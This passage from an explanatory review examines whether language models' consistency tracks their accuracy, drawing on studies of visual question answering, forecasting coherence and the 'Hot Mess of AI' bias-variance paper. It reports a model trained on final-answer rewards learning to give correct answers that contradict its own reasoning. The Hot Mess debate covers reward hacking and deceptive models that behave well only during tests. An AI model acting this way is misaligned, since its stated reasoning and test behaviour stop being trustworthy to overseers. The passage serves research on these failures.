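Other comparisons of larger and smaller models measure consistency differently. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) paired each question about a visual illusion with its opposite, so a consistent model should change its answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its answer on 88.1% of pairs, and the lighter Flash-Lite on 78.0%. The two models were closer in how often they answered both questions correctly, at 59.7% and 55.7% of pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5 was consistent on 92.3% of pairs but right on both questions in only 61.2%, so about a third of its consistent pairs were wrong on both questions.

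*MM-R³* (2024) compared smaller and larger versions of BLIP-2 and LLaVA. The larger versions were more accurate on all three tasks. They were also more consistent when the researchers reworded questions or changed the style of images, but not reliably so on a task that involved reasoning from context. None of these studies measured conditional sub-question accuracy across several sizes of one recent model.

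### Right answers that contradict their own reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can contradict the answer. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) give an example in which a model works out that X = −11 and then gives 10, the correct answer, as its final answer. In a study from April 2026, they measured how often this happens by using a language model to identify the conclusion that the reasoning supports and compare it with the final answer. The correct-but-inconsistent rate is the share of all responses in which the final answer is correct but doesn't match that conclusion.

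The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that earn a high reward. A response earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. On a test set of 2,500 questions from five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the correct-but-inconsistent rate also rose, from 1.7% to 6.2%. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent therefore hardly changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%, though it had been about 51% early in training.

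This reward depends only on the final answer, so the model isn't penalized for contradicting its own reasoning. For each question, the model makes eight attempts, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If four attempts are correct, each of those scores about +1 and each of the others about −1. Suppose the correct answer is 10. An attempt that derives −11 but answers 10 gets the same +1 as one with sound reasoning, and it would have scored −1 if it had given the answer it derived. The model therefore scores higher by ignoring its reasoning when that reasoning is wrong and it can guess the correct answer another way.

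Contradictions also became more common among wrong answers. By the end of training, about 19% of all answers contradicted the reasoning given for them. Combined with the accuracy figures, this implies a rate of roughly 28% among wrong answers and 12% among right ones. Answers that contradicted their reasoning were therefore still more likely to be wrong than those that didn't.

Rewarding better reasoning prevented this increase. Jia and colleagues had a language model rank the correct attempts at each question by the quality of their reasoning, then raised the reward for the better ones and lowered it for the worse ones. After the same amount of training, accuracy was 55.9% and the correct-but-inconsistent rate was 1.2%, slightly lower than before training. Language models judged the reasoning in both training and testing, so the trained model may partly have learned to write in a way that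 satisfies such judges. That could not explain the higher accuracy, which depends only on the final answers.

Jia and colleagues also compared the 7B model with a 3B model from the same family. The 7B model started with a lower correct-but-inconsistent rate, but the rate rose in both models when training rewarded only the final answer. The researchers conclude that scale reduces the problem without removing its cause. The reward-based explanation applies to models of any size, but two sizes are too few to establish whether the problem keeps shrinking with scale, or how quickly.

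The comparison also tests only whether the reasoning fits the answer, not whether it fits the picture. For example, a response would pass if it described yellow bananas as green and said that this variety is ripe when green.

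## Forecasting: coherent probabilities and Brier scores

Forecasting provides the most direct measurement of the correlation between consistency and accuracy across models. Researchers can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another as soon as the model gives them, then calculate its Brier score once they know what happened. Paleka and colleagues did both in December 2024 with eight language models. The more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but the correlation ranged from below zero to 0.92, depending on the check and the questions.

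### Contradictory forecasts in 2023

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often gave contradictory forecasts. In one pair of questions, the researchers asked whether women will hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 and whether they will not. They scored violations of consistency from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation.

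| Check | What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Four wordings get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts of a sports record or a running total never move the wrong way over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

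GPT-4 was more consistent on every check, but only slightly on Bayes' rule. The high violation rates for Bayes' rule are partly due to a stricter measure. The researchers took the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of just over 0.04 counted as a strong violation, while the probabilities of an event and its opposite had to add up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8.

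Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on paraphrases. Fluri and colleagues could not compare consistency with accuracy because the events had not happened yet.

### Contradictions as betting profits

Fluri and colleagues used a different formula for each check, which makes the scores hard to compare or add up. Paleka and colleagues introduced an arbitrage metric that measures every check in the same unit, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

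The forecaster's probabilities are the opening prices in a market, and the trader can move each price. Moving an event's price from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not. Either amount can be negative. If prices stayed fixed, the trader could repeat a winning set of bets forever and make unlimited profit from even a tiny contradiction in the probabilities.

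Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The trader's best move is to change the prices to about 45% and 55%. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second, for a profit of about 0.010. The profit is the same if the event does not happen. For an event with probability a and an opposite with probability b, the general formula is:

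violation = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

| a | b | a + b | √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.057 |

Both sums differ from 1 by 0.1, but the second violation is more than five times as large by this metric. A 1% chance of the opposite implies a 99% chance of the event, or odds of 99 to 1, while the forecaster's 89% means odds of only about 8 to 1. In the first pair, the conflicting odds are 1 to 1 and 2 to 3. The metric therefore penalizes contradictions most when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

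The researchers' other measure, the frequentist metric, asks whether the gap could be noise. It imagines a forecaster that simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs, then compares the observed gap with the random error of such a forecaster. For an event and its opposite, the formula is:

violation = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

The two pairs in the table score 0.14 and 0.30, and anything above 0.129 fails. By this metric, the second pair is only about twice as bad as the first.

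Some consistency checks are stricter than others. If a forecaster gives 70% to A and 60% to B, the conjunction check allows any probability from 30% to 60% for both happening. If the forecaster also gives B a 50% chance given A, the conditional check allows only 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. A forecast of 60% for both happening would pass the conjunction check but have an arbitrage violation of 0.065 on the conditional check, more than six times the failure threshold of 0.01.

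### Ten checks and two sets of questions

Paleka and colleagues collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and used language models to generate another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, and the outcomes were known by September 2024. A language model then combined the questions into groups for ten checks. Each check used 200 groups of questions from the sites and 300 from the news.

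The eight models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most made forecasts both by giving a probability directly and by writing out their reasoning first. Forecasters received each question separately, so they could not see their earlier answers. The researchers excluded forecasters that did worse than random guessing, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger.

In the table, a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters had better Brier scores. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the result for a forecaster that assigns 50% to everything.

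| Check | Sites: arbitrage | Sites: frequentist | News: arbitrage | News: frequentist | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 | Passes |
| Consequence: if A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 | Passes |
| Conjunction: limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 | Passes |
| Disjunction: limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 | Passes |
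| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 | Passes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 | Fails |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 | Fails |
| Conditional, three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | Fails |
| Expected evidence: P(A) equals its average over B and not B | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 | Passes |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 | – |

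The conditional checks had strong correlations in all four columns. Negation is the simplest check to understand and run, but on the news questions the forecasters that did better on it had slightly worse Brier scores.

The last column suggests a reason. On the news questions, the three checks that the 50% forecaster fails had correlations of at least 0.63, and the only other check above 0.3 was conjunction. By staying close to 50%, a model can pass most of the remaining checks but not the conditional checks, and it also tends to get a poor Brier score. Paleka and colleagues don't test this explanation. The negation result could also be due to chance.

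The mix of questions can also change which forecaster looks more accurate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about rare events, which have a 5% chance of happening, and 50 about events with a 50% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the other questions, for a Brier score of 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves its score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an overall score of about 0.10. A set with more rare-event questions could reverse their order, which could also reverse the apparent correlation between accuracy and consistency.

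### Violations by a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, still failed many of the checks. The table shows the share of groups that failed under the arbitrage metric, alongside published results for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

| Check | o1-mini, sites | o1-mini, news | GPT-4o-mini, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 27% |
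| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 10% |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 20% |
| Disjunction | 48% | 48% | 13% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% | 38% |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% | 63% | 75% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 88% |
| Conditional, three events | 30% | 54% | 85% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 27% |

On the news questions, o1-mini failed seven of the ten checks more often than GPT-4o-mini, and its average violation was about twice as large (0.06 against 0.03). It did better on the other three, which are the only checks that a constant forecast of 50% fails. Which model is more consistent therefore depends on the checks used, and an average over all ten hides this difference.

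### Few forecasters and a possible common cause

Paleka and colleagues list 15 forecasters but excluded at least one, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that answered directly, so each correlation comes from at most 14 data points. For a correlation r across n forecasters, a standard approximate 95% confidence interval runs from tanh(arctanh(r) − 1.96/√(n − 3)) to tanh(arctanh(r) + 1.96/√(n − 3)).

| Correlation with Brier score | r | 95% interval, n = 14 | 95% interval, n = 8 |
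|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional check, sites, arbitrage | 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.97 | 0.61 to 0.99 |
| Conditional check, news, arbitrage | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.90 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| All checks, news, frequentist | 0.66 | 0.20 to 0.88 | −0.08 to 0.93 |
| All checks, news, arbitrage | 0.49 | −0.05 to 0.81 | −0.33 to 0.89 |
| Negation, news, arbitrage | −0.36 | −0.75 to 0.21 | −0.85 to 0.46 |

If the researchers had excluded three forecasters, leaving 12, the interval for the correlation of 0.66 would be 0.14 to 0.89. Even these intervals are probably too narrow because they assume the forecasters are independent, when many are the same model with two different prompts and three of the models are different sizes of Llama 3.1. The last column is therefore calculated as if the study had only eight independent forecasters, one per model.

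The 0.92 correlation is also the highest of 40 for individual checks, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. The 0.71 correlation on the news questions is a useful second measurement, though it comes from the same forecasters. Together, the two correlations are good evidence that the conditional check tracked accuracy among these models, but they don't establish how closely.

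General ability may account for some of this correlation. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated Brier scores with error rates on the college-level questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Consistency across all ten checks had a higher correlation with Brier scores under both metrics.

A third factor can fully explain the correlation between two measures only if it correlates with each of them at least as strongly as they correlate with each other. MMLU scores do not meet this condition, so they cannot explain the whole correlation. But MMLU is an imperfect measure of general ability, and with so few forecasters the gap between 0.55 and 0.62 could easily be due to chance, so general ability remains a plausible explanation for much of the correlation.

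Training dates complicate the comparison further. A model with more recent training data may know more about the events leading up to a question, which would improve its Brier score without making its probabilities more consistent. Paleka and colleagues note that a stronger model can have a worse Brier score if its training data end earlier. This would weaken the correlation, so the published figures could also be too low.

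*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) uses the conditional check because of its reported correlation with accuracy, and searches for questions on which a model contradicts itself badly. But the correlation does not show that inconsistency on a particular question predicts inaccuracy on that question, so these may not be the questions the model forecasts worst.

### Replication with stock returns

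The closest replication, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), found an even stronger correlation. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The paper tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a day. Each model received the stock's last 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and gave probabilities for 14 events about the next day's return.

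Incoherence was measured as the largest profit a trader could guarantee per unit staked, using all 14 probabilities at once. In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to either one, although the first two add up to 78.33%. A trader who bets a third of a unit on each of the first two and a third against the combined event makes 0.011 units whatever the return.

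Average profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models still ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The same kind of approximation gives an interval of about 0.74 to 0.97 for this correlation.

This result needs more caution than the interval suggests. Andrews and Sarkar calculated both incoherence and the Brier scores from the same 14 probabilities, so incoherence directly worsens the scores. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower squared error under every possible outcome. This effect accounts for at least 0.003 of Mistral Small 3.2's Brier score, and possibly much more, while the models' scores span only 0.019. This is less of a problem for Paleka and colleagues, because they scored accuracy only on the original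 questions.

The Brier scores also measure a narrow skill. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster that relied only on that distribution would score about 0.205, in the middle of the observed range. The more accurate models were therefore better mainly at stating how often returns of each size occur, which requires little knowledge of the world. A forecaster might do this well and still predict elections poorly.

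Several models also had training data that extended past the test period. If a model had memorized the outcomes, its forecasts would be both accurate and coherent, creating a correlation that doesn't reflect forecasting ability. Memorization seems to have had little effect, because even the best Brier score was close to the 0.205 benchmark.

Coherence also depended heavily on the prompt. Telling GPT-OSS-120B how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent, while adding a news headline made them much less coherent. Irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold. These changes are large compared with the differences between many models, so the models might rank differently with another prompt.

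Training a model to forecast can improve its consistency on most checks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-8B before and after such training, on questions from Paleka and colleagues that resolve by 2028. Average arbitrage violations fell by 75% on conjunction, 67% on consequence and 33% on paraphrase, but consistency on negation got worse. Negation also changed differently from the other checks in the 2024 results for news questions.

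Andrews and Sarkar note that people make incoherent probability judgments too. One example is scope insensitivity, a failure to adjust estimates enough when the size of an outcome changes. Paleka and colleagues connect it with the monotonicity check. These biases don't show whether more coherent people are better forecasters.

### Making forecasts consistent

If consistency itself improved accuracy, correcting contradictory forecasts should lower their Brier scores. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Each increase represents only five cases and could be chance, but the improvement clearly did not spread to the other checks.

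Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects a model's forecast. It generates questions related to the original, asks the model for their probabilities, and calculates the consistent prices that the trader would choose. The trader's price for the original question becomes the new forecast. The program can repeat this on its corrected forecasts. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results on the news questions after four rounds.

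| Rule enforced | Failures on that rule | Average violation, all checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Enforcing negation made the forecasts less accurate and less consistent overall. Failures on the conjunction check, for example, rose from 20% to 65%. Enforcing only paraphrase or only expected evidence improved the Brier score by about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

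The gain from paraphrases may come from averaging. When two wordings receive different probabilities, the trader's price is their average in log odds, so forecasts of 70% and 40% become 55.5%. Averaging noisy forecasts tends to reduce error, so this gain does not require any benefit from consistency itself. Negation similarly averages the original forecast with the one implied by the opposite question. If a model is worse at forecasting opposite questions, that average can be less accurate than the original forecast.

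Correcting the forecasts can make some of them less accurate even when the trader is certain to profit, because the guarantee covers the group of questions as a whole. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any win by five points is also a win by at least one. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both.

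If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, the correction improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the forecast for the smaller margin was exactly right and the correction makes it worse. The total squared distance from the truth still falls, from 0.040 to 0.025, because the other forecast improves by more.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether a trained model could do better than such a calculation. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search to answer questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test, and related questions that another model generated. GPT-5.1 was still very inconsistent. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite had a mean squared gap of 0.047, or typically about 22 percentage points.

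Correcting only that contradiction would improve accuracy modestly. If the sum of the two probabilities differs from 1 by d, shifting both equally so that they add up to 1 reduces their mean squared error by exactly d²/4, however the question resolves. For GPT-5.1, the average reduction is about 0.012 across the questions and their opposites. Its Brier score on the original questions was 0.152, so most of its error would remain even if every such pair added up to 1.

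The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise each forecast after reading GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning for the whole group of related questions. Training penalized inaccurate forecasts, contradictions and large departures from the original forecasts about equally. The table compares the trained model with other methods on 1,587 test questions. Negative numbers are improvements.

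| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations where probabilities should total 1 | Change in monotonicity violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Two methods removed every contradiction, but one made the forecasts only slightly more accurate and the other made them less accurate. Averaging ten forecasts for the same question improved accuracy the most, even though it left many contradictions in place.

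The trained model improved the Brier score by 20% on the opposite questions, about twice as much as on the originals. After its revisions, the forecasts for a question and its opposite nearly added up to 1, so they must have had similar Brier scores. GPT-5.1's initial forecasts were therefore probably less accurate on the opposite questions, with a Brier score of around 0.17. If GPT-4o-mini was also less accurate on opposite questions, this would explain why enforcing negation made its forecasts worse.

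Consistency cannot explain all of the trained model's gain in accuracy, because the model also learned from the outcomes of earlier questions. When the researchers withheld GPT-5.1's reasoning and supplied only the probabilities, the improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as the improvement from choosing the nearest consistent probabilities. Most of the gain depended on the evidence behind the conflicting forecasts.

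## Whether the errors of larger models are random or systematic

Averaging ten of GPT-5.1's forecasts for the same question improved its Brier score, so part of its error must have varied between attempts. Random errors like these make a model's answers inconsistent when someone repeats a question. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, which a model repeats every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how the balance between the two kinds of error changes as models grow and as they reason for longer. The results for model size were mixed, and the paper's conclusions about future AI systems drew heavy criticism.

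### Squared bias and variance

Statisticians usually split error into bias and variance to study a training method. They train many models and see how much the predictions differ. Hägele and colleagues instead take one trained model and ask it the same question many times. Squared bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the truth, and variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average:

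total error = squared bias + variance

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B, and a model answers B in 60% of its attempts and C in 40%. Each attempt counts as a probability of 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the average answer is 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C.

- The squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32.
- An answer of B is 0.32 from the average by the same calculation, and an answer of C is 0.72 from it. The variance is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48.
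- The total error is 0.80. This is the Brier score, added up over the options.

The variance of 0.48 is also the probability that two attempts give different answers (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). This is true whenever a model picks a single option, so researchers can measure variance by comparing attempts, without an answer key, but they need the key to measure bias.

Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, here 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.6. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 means its errors have no systematic part.

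The ratio is misleading if one reads it as a measure of unreliability, as an invented example shows:

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |

The larger model has a quarter of the error and disagrees with itself half as often, but its error-incoherence is twice as high.

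The paper's main results use another version of the split, which compares the logarithms of probabilities. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers replace zeros with a tiny number. When a model answers with a single letter, as the Qwen3 models appear to have done, this version of error-incoherence works out at approximately:

(1 − consistency) / (1 − accuracy)

Consistency here is the share of answers that match the most common one, as in Ding's study. A model with 70% consistency and 50% accuracy has an error-incoherence of 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%. If a larger model has 85% consistency and 80% accuracy, its error-incoherence is 0.15 / 0.20 = 75%. The ratio therefore rises whenever the share of wrong answers falls by a larger proportion than the share of inconsistent ones, even if the model becomes more consistent.

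### Thirty answers to each question

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. The research dates from the summer of 2025, so it covers no newer models. The tasks came from four sources:

- GPQA, a set of difficult science questions
- MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge
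- SWE-bench, in which a model fixes problems in real software and automated tests check its code
- Model-Written Evals, which ask about safety-related behavior such as resisting shutdown

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each. Variance on these tests therefore includes the effect of the examples as well as the randomness in the model's choice of words.

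### Longer reasoning

The clearest result, from Hägele and colleagues, is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model's reasoning was longer on average. It was also higher on software tasks that took more actions. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones were more accurate, but error-incoherence at a given reasoning length hardly depended on size.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for it, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one.

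A forum post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper*, argues that this control is not enough. With a short chain of reasoning, a model may only be able to justify one or two of the options, but with a long one it can make a plausible case for any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of which model answered it.

Another of the paper's results suggests that longer reasoning does not itself make answers more random. When the researchers raised models' reasoning budgets through the developers' settings, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length were the cause, error-incoherence should have risen. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives models more chance to notice and correct mistakes. Models may also write more on attempts where they are undecided, which would explain why long attempts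 vary more even if length is not the cause.

Error-incoherence could fall as questions get harder, because a hard question might lead a model to the same wrong answer every time. In the first worked example, where the model chooses between B and C, error-incoherence equals accuracy, so fewer right answers would lower it. The observed rise is therefore a finding about these models and questions, although a commenter on the paper called it trivial, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are random. The rise is also useful whatever its cause, since an unusually long chain of reasoning is a sign that another attempt might give a different answer.

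### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, the researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Accuracy rose with size in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, whereas variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones.

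The results on GPQA were similar. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 also showed broadly the same pattern, except that error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions did not rise with size in Llama 3.

Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the fall on the easy questions. The calculation assumes that the key is always right, so if the key is wrong and a good model gives the same correct answer every time, this is counted as bias. As models stop making real mistakes on easy questions, faulty questions make up more of the remaining measured error. Ding judged that a minority of GPQA questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, and the same may be true of MMLU.

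On the hard questions, larger models can have higher error-incoherence without changing their answers more often. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the raw data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and report that, by most conventional measures, larger models are more consistent on these questions, even though their error-incoherence is higher. This pattern would follow from the approximate formula above if accuracy improved faster than consistency.

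### A toy optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function here had four variables. Each model took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Squared bias was the distance between the average end point and the true minimum, and variance was the scatter of the end points.

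Larger models had lower bias and variance, but bias fell much faster with size. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Some of the smaller models went off course and stopped making progress, which kept their variance low.

The variance in this experiment came from the different starting points. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a second run from the same starting point would have ended in the same place. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a model's answers to a repeated question would vary.

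### Averaging several answers

The remaining experiment tested whether averaging makes errors less random. The researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. In the worked example with options B and C, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and leave the squared bias at 0.32, so error-incoherence would fall from 60% to 27%.

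Statistical theory predicts this result for any set of independent attempts, so the experiment is more a check of the arithmetic than evidence about o4-mini. Averaging also helps an agent that acts in the world very little, because it cannot undo many of its actions and try again.

### The hot mess essay and its survey

The paper takes its name from an essay by its co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher. His "hot mess theory of intelligence" holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). He observed that people are intelligent but often undermine their own plans. For this reason, he doubted the assumption, made in many arguments about the danger of highly intelligent AI, that such a system would pursue a single goal relentlessly.

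Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a survey of 14 people, who all had a PhD or were studying for one and had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. He did not tell them his hypothesis. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five people, one of whom had also contributed to the list, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

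Within each category, the more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. Participants also considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

Using separate groups prevented the participants from deliberately matching their two rankings, but it could not remove assumptions that both groups shared. For example, Sohl-Dickstein says people may find the behavior of intelligent creatures harder to understand and mistake this for incoherence. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that puzzle an observer.

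The participants agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined three criteria: how well an entity's behavior fits a single fixed goal, how well it fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A large company that has many goals but doesn't undermine itself could rank low on the first and high on the last. The survey, which Sohl-Dickstein himself called a pilot study, is therefore evidence of how a few researchers use the word "coherent", not of how the behavior of AI models changes as they become more capable.

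*The Hot Mess of AI* presents the survey alongside its experiments. The paper reverses the survey's coherence rankings and labels the result "error-incoherence", although no participant considered what fraction of an entity's errors came from variance. The survey therefore doesn't support the paper's findings about that fraction.

Early critics of the essay thought the hot mess theory would offer little reassurance even if it were true. In a discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the argument works only if a powerful agent has to be more coherent than a weaker one to harm it. Jakub argued in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that the important question is how much influence a system has over its surroundings. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this by treating an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total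 capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability triples while that fraction halves, the agent becomes 50% more effective.

### Industrial accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently and not in pursuit of a stable goal. In their blog post, they compare such failures to industrial accidents. In their example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

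An important exception to this conclusion is a model trained toward the wrong objective, which may pursue that objective consistently. The researchers believe their own tasks had no such flaw. Elsewhere, they worry that this bias could come to dominate as better models eliminate other errors. They therefore want more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developers wanted.

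RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected to the choice of ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 makes almost no errors, but its error-incoherence is close to 100%. RobertM saw no reason to think this would stop such a model from pursuing harmful goals coherently. In the comments, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper replied that the example describes a fairly safe model, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. That inference is reasonable if the model's rare errors come from pursuing wrong goals, but if they are slips in arithmetic, the ratio is not evidence about its goals.

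The authors conceded more about the word "incoherence". One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for AI safety. *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" in its conference abstract and "error-incoherence" in its revised version. The revised blog post also says that the measure's relationship with model intelligence is inconsistent.

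The revised abstract still emphasizes that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM considers this selective, since error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell on four of the five groups of questions. The author who defended the ratio replied that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the paper's three main comparisons. But those two are the survey and the toy optimizer, and the third, which is the only one that measures language models, has mixed results.

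Inferring a model's goals from its answers to exam questions is a bigger step. RobertM points out that a model can be biased because it lacks ability, as the smallest toy optimizers were, rather than because it has a different goal. He also argues that the experiments could not detect a deceptive model, one that behaves well during tests in order to pursue its own aims later. The defending author replies that a deceptive model counts as biased, because it would consistently cause an outcome its developers did not want. But it would do so only after the tests. During them, it would give the desired answers, and its remaining errors could be entirely random.

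Another commenter, David Johnston, gave the best defense of the paper's relevance. If a highly capable system had the wrong objective, it could identify which actions served that objective and would usually take them, so its failures would be consistent. He mentions a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of to collect a coin. A system that picked a new objective at random each day would undo its own work and achieve little. Random failures are therefore some evidence against a system being both highly capable and directed at the wrong objective. Johnston still thinks a well-calibrated summary would call the paper "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems.

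The two sides also disagree about extrapolation. The defending author expects measured trends to predict the errors of superhuman systems better than thought experiments do, because trends in total error have often held from toy systems up to highly capable models. But trends in how that error divides between bias and variance have a much shorter track record. On hard questions, the trend with model size is noisy even within Qwen3, and it is absent on MMLU in Llama 3.

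### Varied answers that are not errors

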